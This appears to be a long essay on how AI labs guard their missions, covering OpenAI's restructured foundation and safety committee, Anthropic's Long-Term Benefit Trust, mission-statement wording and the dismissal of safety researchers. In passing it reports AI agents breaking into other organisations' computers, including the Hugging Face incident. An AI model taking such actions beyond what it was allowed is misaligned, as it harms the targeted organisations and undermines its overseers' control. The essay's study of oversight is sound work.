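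The two explanations lead to different remedies. If Fried and Reiter are right, a guardian's power needs a limit, such as the kill switch. If the trouble was a lack of practical power, a kill switch gives investors a lawful way to win a dispute they would have won anyway. A guardian would then benefit more from having its own investigators, a successor ready to take over, and the trust of enough employees to keep the company running. The OpenAI board had none of these. It might have kept more employees' support if it had explained itself, though it is hard to know how many would have given up a share sale to back it.

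The claim that both boards defeated their own missions is stronger for Ben & Jerry's than for OpenAI. Unilever made a concession to the licensee, which was the opposite of what the Ben & Jerry's directors wanted. For OpenAI, we have to guess what would have happened if the board had left Altman in place. Most of Kahn's sources thought the Superalignment team fared worse after the crisis, which supports Fried and Reiter. But WilmerHale's conclusion raises a further doubt, because if the directors dismissed Altman because they believed he misled them, they were doing what any board might do, and the case is less about guardians sacrificing profit for a mission.

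The harm to investors is also harder to measure than it looks. Gioino estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. That period overlaps with January 2022, when investors sold the shares because Unilever had bid for a large consumer-health business. OpenAI's investors lost nothing in the end.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors, who happened to be on the same side, defeated a board that had every legal power it needed. No lab has yet had a public crisis in which most of the staff supported the board or trust against the investors, which would be a much better test of whether such a body can protect a mission.

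### OpenAI's recapitalisation and its conditions

OpenAI still needed far more money than its old structure could easily raise, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to reduce a planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is headquartered and incorporated, respectively. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

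The attorneys general let the deal go ahead on conditions. The ones that bear most on safety are these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation's board. It can order extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.
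- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not be a director of the company. He can attend its board meetings and see what its directors see.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, counting Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

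On paper, the committee is better able to protect the mission than the 2023 board was in one important respect. It can stop a single model and leave everyone in their jobs, so staff have much less reason to revolt. The old board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. The conditions also address part of the information problem, because Kolter no longer has to rely on the chief executive to tell him what the company's board has discussed.

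Fried is unimpressed. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board himself and that nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board. Most of the company's overseers are therefore reviewing their own decisions. Fried thinks these directors are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but he worries about their successors decades from now, whom investors still could not remove. He also suspects that if the conditions make it hard to sell shares to the public, OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to loosen them. He does not think dropping the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement matters much, because the conditions still require attention to safety.

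Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 partly addresses the complaint about overlapping boards. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment also appears to satisfy the condition about separate directors about a month before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the training of models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI safety institute. He remains a senior adviser to the institute's successor, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

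Few people are better qualified than Christiano to question OpenAI's test results. He can see what is missing from a technical report, so he need not rely on the company's own experts, as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's. But he is only one member of the committee, and OpenAI has not described its staff, budget or workload in any detail.

The committee's clearest power, halting a release, also comes late in the process and would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The committee oversees development too, and might have asked beforehand how securely OpenAI tested its agents. Outsiders do not know whether it did, or whether it had any part in August's pause in training.

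### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic's founders were free to choose the company's structure, and they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale, describes how the trust fits into a listed company. The trust is less involved in daily decisions than the body that guards OpenAI's mission.

| | OpenAI Foundation's board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
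| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses its members | The existing directors | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Power over the company's directors | Appoints and can remove all of them | Elects and can remove a majority |
| Power over a model | Its committee can halt a release | None directly |
| What it learns | The committee's chair sees the company board's papers | Advance notice of some major actions |
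| Who can remove it | No investor, though the attorneys general can go to court | A large enough majority of shareholders |

Anthropic's trust has five seats, each with a one-year term. In late October 2026, one seat was empty and the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust owns a single "Class T" share, which has no claim on profits and no expiry date, and uses it to elect most of the directors. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

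If Anthropic's trustees thought a new model too dangerous to release, they could advise the company's leaders to hold it back. If the leaders refused, the trustees could ask the directors they had elected to intervene. Those directors would have to decide for themselves, though the trustees could replace them if they disagreed with the decision. This process could take weeks, so the trust is better suited to correcting the company's general direction than to stopping a launch.

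The trust also lacked a majority of the sitting directors just before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October the trust had filled three of its four seats on the seven-seat board, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so during those months the trust's directors could not outvote him and the other two directors.

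The trust's only clearly public use of its power has been to appoint directors. Anthropic's safety framework has also provided for the board to consult the trust before changing the framework. If Anthropic followed that rule, the trustees heard in advance that it planned to weaken its pledge to pause. No trustee is known to have objected publicly. They may have agreed with the change, or argued against it privately and lost. Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but there is no public example yet of the trust stopping something that managers wanted.

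#### Who can end the trust

Before the listing, critics doubted that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on unpublished terms. People who worked on the design had explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the majority needed to do so would rise as the trust gained power over the board. Reports have put the final figure at 85%. Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its October filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), which answers the complaint about secrecy.

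The listing also changed who has the votes. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single, jointly owned "Class F" share, which issuing more stock cannot dilute. The public holds the rest, and Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares. An 85% majority of the general vote would therefore need the founders and about 70% of the public's votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them.

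Fried and Reiter, writing in May, pictured investors restraining the trust. Since the listing, the founders matter more, and they have their own interests at stake. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They also run the company that the trust is supposed to check. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has in effect given a formal vote to the alliance of leaders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. One advantage is that a dispute could be settled by a vote rather than a mass walkout. But it also means that the trust is weakest when the founders and employees agree, which is when an outside check would be most useful.

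Employees vote through a special class of stock, and only on certain matters. Rijo reports that they lose the stock if they join a competitor. An employee who quits over safety and goes to another lab therefore gives up her say in the trust's future.

The founders' voting share lapses if their group of seven falls below three members for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, though he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees in October had made a career of AI alignment, whereas Christiano now sits on OpenAI's committee. The founders could also lose control of a vote sooner, because if a majority of them cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes generally divide in the same proportions as the public's.

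#### Money without votes

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. They may have done so, but nobody can check, because there is no identical company without a trust to compare prices with. Anthropic still completed the offering after warning buyers that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote.

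Investors and lenders can still put pressure on Anthropic through its contracts. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, that some of Amazon's money also depends on milestones, and that the chip company Broadcom is in effect lending Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay for equipment. A director who wanted to hold back a model for three months might put a large sum at risk, but outsiders cannot work out how large because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts. No voting structure protects a mission from that kind of pressure, although a company with plenty of cash can resist it for longer.

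### A benefit corporation with no guardian

xAI shows how little the legal label does alone. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change attracted little attention for more than a year. xAI had no trust or foundation to object and no attorney general whose approval it needed, because it had never been a charity. Since SpaceX bought it, Musk's votes have decided who sits on the board above it.

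Keeping public benefit corporation status might not have changed much. Even in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic have that status, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, so users and the general public cannot. When one person controls the company, most of the shareholders who can sue chose to invest alongside that person.

Labs with a board or trust to guard their mission are also not clearly more careful than labs without one. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic above xAI, as one would expect if these guardians worked, but it gave Google DeepMind, which has no guardian, the same grade as OpenAI, which has one. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google turned them down in 2021.

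## Whether the wording of a mission statement changes conduct

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust exist to protect a mission, so the wording of that mission might matter a good deal. In early 2026, critics pointed out that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and took this as a sign that the company cared less about safety. Wording could affect a company's conduct by creating a legal duty, influencing who wants to work there, or guiding staff in everyday decisions. But a company can also change its wording to match what it already does, in which case the change has no effect on its conduct.

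### OpenAI's tax returns

American charities state their mission every year on a public tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the nine returns that OpenAI's nonprofit filed for 2016 to 2024 and found six different wordings of its mission.

| Tax years | What OpenAI changed | "safe AI technology" | "safely" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
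| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2017 | Original text, including a wish to share plans and capabilities openly | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | Cut the sentence about community and open sharing | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself | Yes | No | Yes |
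| 2022–2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence | No | No | No |

Only two of the nine returns included the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every previous filing had included it, but the texts reproduced in the article show otherwise. The mistake is understandable, because all eight earlier returns mentioned "safe AI technology". The article's title is also wrong about the number of changes, since six versions make five changes. In the last revision, OpenAI cut every reference to safety from the mission, along with the phrase about financial return that had been there from the start.

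OpenAI did not sign the 2024 return until 17 November 2025, about three weeks after completing its restructuring. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still uses "safely" elsewhere, in the description of its activities, which links the creation of the Safety and Security Committee to building AI that "safely benefits humanity".

An earlier cut got much less attention. In its return for 2022, OpenAI wrote that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit". The return for 2023 kept the statement about the legal duty but left out the quoted words. That was arguably a bigger loss than the removal of "safely", since those words had given some idea of what the mission required.

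The one-sentence mission, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", dates from before 2025. OpenAI used it in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against the restructuring, quotes the same words from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. For years, OpenAI's tax returns gave a longer mission than its legal documents did.

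Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying it had "rephrased" the mission and that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". But OpenAI also quoted a plan to build "safe AGI and share the benefits with the world", a phrase from its March 2019 announcement of its for-profit arm. Its explanation therefore seems to concern a much older rewording, and leaves unclear why OpenAI changed the wording in its tax return when it did.

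In several cases OpenAI changed its conduct before it changed its mission statement, the reverse of what one would expect if the wording steered the company. It withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 because it feared misuse. It then dropped the sentence about open sharing from the mission statement in the tax return it signed that November, a date recorded in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. This cut had a plausible safety reason, so a shorter mission statement does not always mean a less careful company.

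OpenAI's statements about money did little to limit its commercial activity. In its original application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it did not plan "any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It later set up a for-profit arm, sold subscriptions to ChatGPT and accepted billions of dollars from Microsoft, while its tax returns described a mission "unconstrained" by financial return.

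"Safely" has a similar history. The tax return that introduced it was due by 15 November 2023, and OpenAI signed the next one, which kept it, on 13 November 2024. Between those dates, the company gave staff nine days to test GPT-4o and closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. It paused training over the Astra model in August 2026, nine months after the word was dropped. The word clearly wasn't enough to prevent the earlier decisions, though it would be wrong to conclude that it did harm.

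### Legal duty

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the 2025 change. He thinks it signals that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also makes a narrower and stronger legal argument that, because neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

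Jesse Fried disagrees. He told Fortune (2026) that the removal was "not that consequential", given the attorneys general's conditions and the Foundation's veto.

Each of them is right about a different part of the arrangement. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) supports Fried because it bars the company's directors from weighing shareholders' interests "or any other interest" on safety questions, so a director can't defend a risky launch by pointing to revenue. But the agreement also makes the mission the only standard for judging that launch, and the mission is a single sentence about benefiting humanity.

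Suppose a model could help doctors in countries with too few of them, but testers suspect it could also help someone make a pathogen. A director votes to release it because she believes humanity will gain more than it loses. She has considered only the mission, as the agreement requires. If the mission still included "safely", her critics would have a stronger case, though a court would still have to decide how safe a model must be.

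Fried's relaxed view is also somewhat at odds with Fried and Reiter's complaint that OpenAI's goal is too open-ended, because removing a qualifying word makes the goal even broader.

The Charter narrows this gap somewhat. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out the mission. The Charter has a section on long-term safety, so a regulator could use it to argue that an unsafe launch does not serve the mission. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before changing its stated mission, which makes another quiet edit less likely. Outside safety and security decisions, however, directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain regrets that they may do this in decisions about lobbying, which can do a lot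 to shape the safety rules a company will face.

Fried has the better argument about the 2025 edit itself, because the nonprofit's articles of incorporation already contained the shorter wording. Ebrahim's criticism applies better to the mission OpenAI has had in its legal documents for years. Willison notes that a mission on a tax return carries some legal weight, since the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption, but they are unlikely to rule on whether a model is safe to release.

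Willison also looked at Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic gave its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". It later changed the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity" and kept that wording in every subsequent certificate up to 2024. Its 2026 mission statement used nearly identical words.

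Neither version of Anthropic's legal purpose contains "safe" or "safely". The closest word is "responsibly", which a director could interpret in almost as many ways as "benefit". Yet the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade of any lab, which suggests that a company can take safety seriously without mentioning it in its legal purpose. The change from "improvement" to "long-term benefit" might favour caution by leading directors to consider later consequences, but there is no sign that it altered any particular decision.

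### Recruitment

A mission could matter more through the people it attracts. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Vanessa Burbano, 2016) reports experiments on two online freelance marketplaces. Workers who learned that an employer was socially responsible asked for less pay for the same job. An AI lab with a convincing mission can probably recruit people who care about safety, some of whom could earn more elsewhere or would otherwise refuse to work on AI.

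This gives staff some power over the company, because people who joined for the mission may resign if they think their employer has abandoned it, as Jan Leike did. But the 2025 edit to the mission in OpenAI's tax return probably had almost no effect on who applied, because recruits see the website, where the short mission has appeared for years.

Hiring for a mission can also go wrong. In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado (2010) compared two Bolivian commercial lenders that both aimed to help poor people. BancoSol hired a mixture of people with social and financial backgrounds, and they came into serious conflict over how to do the job. Los Andes avoided this conflict by hiring mostly graduates with little work experience and training them in its own way of lending. Two lenders are a small sample, and an AI lab can hardly staff its safety work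 with beginners. Still, the lenders had much the same stated purpose but differed in how they hired and trained their staff.

### Everyday decisions

Most decisions at a lab never reach a director or a court. A team lead deciding whether to launch now or test for another month can sincerely cite "benefits all of humanity" in support of either choice. Launching now would get a useful tool to people who need it sooner, while more testing might prevent harm to those same people, and the mission does not rank these benefits.

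OpenAI has used its mission in both ways. A spokesperson told ABC News that the best way to accomplish it was to develop products that help people solve problems. OpenAI warned in its Charter that the last stages of developing AGI could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. Restoring "safely" would help a little, because it would make safety a condition of success instead of one benefit among many. But the team lead still wouldn't know whether a month of testing was enough. She would find it far more useful to have a rule that any unexplained result in a dangerous-capability test delays the launch, although such a rule would be out of place in a mission statement.

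Research on other companies suggests that publishing a company's values does little on its own. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found no relation between the values that large American companies advertised on their websites and how well the companies performed. But companies did perform better when employees considered their top managers trustworthy and ethical.

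*Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim, 2019) studied purpose as employees experienced it, using about 500,000 survey responses from American workers. One score combined answers about whether work had a special meaning and whether people felt proud of what the company achieved. A separate clarity score used answers about whether management made its expectations clear and knew where the company was going. The paper tested whether these scores predicted a company's later profits and share returns, allowing for how well it was already doing.

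A strong sense of purpose alone was not related to financial performance. Companies did better when employees reported both a strong purpose and clear direction from management. This result came from the answers of middle managers and professional staff, not those of senior executives or hourly workers. If the same holds at AI labs, an outsider would learn more by asking team leads what they think the company wants than by reading its mission statement.

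This study measured financial performance, not safety. If a company is clear that its purpose is to grow, that clarity would help it launch products faster. Most of the surveyed companies were also trying to get onto a list of good employers, so they were not very typical. The study gives some reason to think that clarity makes a purpose more effective, but not that a company with a clear purpose will be careful.

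Studies of hybrid organisations, which pursue a social purpose but fund themselves through sales, look at a more relevant outcome, mission drift. This is the characteristic problem of such organisations, and it means gradually putting income ahead of the purpose. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially by the time its staff and Microsoft brought Sam Altman back.

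*Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana, Sengul and colleagues, 2015) followed French enterprises that hire long-term unemployed people and sell what they produce. It measured social performance by what happened to these workers when they left, mainly whether they found regular jobs. Enterprises whose founders had stressed the social mission early on did better on this measure. But they also tended to be less productive commercially, which offset part of the social gain.

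The researchers compared several enterprises in detail to see how some avoided this trade-off. One effective approach was to make separate groups responsible for the social and commercial work and have them meet regularly to negotiate when their goals conflicted. This is fairly close to the compromise in which a lab keeps a separate safety body but also has safety staff work alongside researchers. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had the different job of promoting the mission to colleagues, and it had no publicly known power to negotiate over a launch. A lab would also find it harder to tell whether the approach was working, because preventing a rare disaster is much harder to measure than finding someone a job.

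### The promise to assist a rival

A company can also make its purpose specific. In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Unlike the mission, this promise commits OpenAI to something that would clearly cost it money. OpenAI would still judge which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, and it says it will work out the details case by case. When several labs are close together, it could argue that no rival will get there first. But an outsider could at least ask OpenAI which companies qualify and what it would need to see before stepping aside, and there is no comparable question to ask about benefiting humanity.

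The promise's status is now uncertain, because OpenAI has neither clearly withdrawn it nor publicly acted on it. The attorneys general secured it in 2025 by making the company adopt the Charter, which a lawyer in Delaware's office called "one of the key concessions". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind it. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that left the promise out, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That conclusion goes a little too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August with the promise intact.

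In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a promise like OpenAI's to step aside would make the race safer by bringing enmity close to zero. The benefit depends on whether OpenAI would keep the promise and whether its rivals believe it would. They have little reason to rely on it, because OpenAI left it out of its latest principles and nobody can easily enforce it.

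## Whether a united workforce protects safety or discourages dissent

Outsiders can't do much if OpenAI ignores its promise to help a rival, but employees might be able to. They see test results that outsiders never see, and no lab can train a model without them, so a workforce that agrees about safety could make it harder for the lab to break a promise. But a united workforce doesn't always push for caution. People who believe strongly in their company may find it awkward to tell colleagues that a launch looks dangerous, and may too readily believe that every rival is worse. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they defeated a board whose job was to protect the mission.

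### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for discussing this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Leaders listen more to complaints from people who could leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty delays their departure and gives their complaints time to work. By this argument, a lab whose staff believe in its mission should hear more objections than one whose staff would simply take another job.

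Hirschman also saw how loyalty can go wrong. If people would lose a lot by leaving, leaders know that few will leave and can ignore complaints. He discussed the officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, expecting their objections but not acting on them. Some stayed because they thought policy would be worse without them, a reason that gets stronger as the policy gets worse. Many people at Anthropic reason similarly about their company's place in the AI race.

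Whether people speak up also depends on how those who spoke up before were treated. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being punished or humiliated. In a 1996 study, she expected better-run hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. Nurses in eight units at two hospitals answered a survey about their team and its manager, while investigators collected data on drug errors for six months. The units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then ranked the units by how openly staff talked about mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

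The better units probably admitted more errors rather than making more. Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson reached this explanation only after her original prediction failed. But her 1999 study of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer supported the general idea, since teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from mistakes and performed better.

A cohesive team can still lack psychological safety, because friends may avoid an argument to stay friends. In a 1994 review of experiments on group decisions, Brian Mullen and colleagues found that cohesion tended to make decisions worse when it came from members liking one another, and better when it came from commitment to the task. An AI lab whose staff share a mission and a social circle, and hold valuable equity, probably has strong cohesion of both kinds.

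### What staff have won

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case of employees forcing a lab to back down. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and estimated that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

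Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

The agreements had threatened employees with losing money if they criticised the company after leaving. They also affected people who stayed, who would rarely have heard a frank account from anyone who had left. Leaders quickly withdrew the agreements, which shows that they will give way to an angry workforce. But the threat applied to every employee's money, whatever their views on AI risk. The Superalignment team's requests for computing power, which affected far fewer people, had mostly failed.

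In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
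- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the following month, according to the Future of Life Institute.

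Employees can also win a concession and later lose it. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It has since dropped that pledge, and the Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the labs now seeking defence work. A DeepMind engineer has brought a claim in Britain that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes the claim. Employees who want to preserve a promise have to organise again each time it is threatened, while leaders can wait for the angriest people to leave.

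The largest recent effort involved employees of several labs. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. She attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer partly to such concerns, but both companies' models had just broken into other organisations' computers, which probably did more to persuade the executives. An advantage of a joint letter over a protest at a single lab is that nobody who signs it is asking their own employer to fall behind alone.

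### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by 1 October 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals. A spokesperson confirmed them in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October, says that OpenAI fired them "last week". The company's public statement about a "breach of trust", which the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), came on 9 October, at least eight days after the dismissals.

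Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It denied that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no example of what any of the three had done.

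The researchers give three different stories:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access so that she could help with recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
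- Balesni had been working with other labs on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

All three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and point out that the article damaged their own work.

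Neither account is complete. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has good reason to control who sees the details. But OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, a point conceded in the letter, and two honest people could disagree about which details in a document were sensitive. If the rules were still changing, dismissal is a harsh penalty for misjudging them, and OpenAI has not explained why a warning would not have been enough. Outsiders had similar difficulty judging a dismissal in January, when OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denied. The Future of Life Institute notes that she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT.

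The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. A cautious employee who cannot tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are permitted will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty without admitting fault by publishing clear rules for working with outside safety groups, as the letter requests.

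The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside organisations that would work inside the company. A formal agreement of this kind protects the evaluator's access, but it can't make an employee willing to point the evaluator to a problem.

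### Anthropic and the belief in being the careful one

Anthropic has had fewer public disputes with its staff. Its critics worry more that employees agree with one another too much.

Jacob Coxon, who researched the first stage of model training, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan quotes him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful.

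If Coxon is right, caring about safety does not by itself slow a lab down. A workforce that fears AI and distrusts its rivals has a strong reason to work faster. But he was describing how people at Anthropic think, not what the company had done. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, though he expected pressure to race to lead to cut corners. He also sensed "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He had worked there for only four months, so he may not have seen much of how the company makes difficult decisions. But he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he was not protecting an investment in the company.

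Shaya Zarkesh knew Anthropic for longer. He joined in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before publishing an open letter, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, grants that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world. His argument is that these good intentions are part of the problem, and it goes roughly as follows:

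1. Employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good.
2. It therefore seems altruistic to keep Anthropic ahead, and a compromise on safety becomes easier to justify if it serves that purpose.
3. The case for staying ahead depends on rivals being untrustworthy, so the company has an incentive to think badly of them.
4. Employees have the same incentive personally. Someone who comes to trust OpenAI more has to wonder whether their own work has made the world worse.

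Zarkesh found it disturbing how strong the reasons had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. He also thinks Anthropic's distrust makes it harder for labs to agree to slow down together, since any agreement would leave ambiguities in which each side has to trust the other. As an example, he points to OpenAI's publication in November of closely guarded data on how fast its models were improving, which he considers an act of good faith. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, says he thought it dismissive of Amodei to give this disclosure a single sentence in an essay. It also says he used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there.

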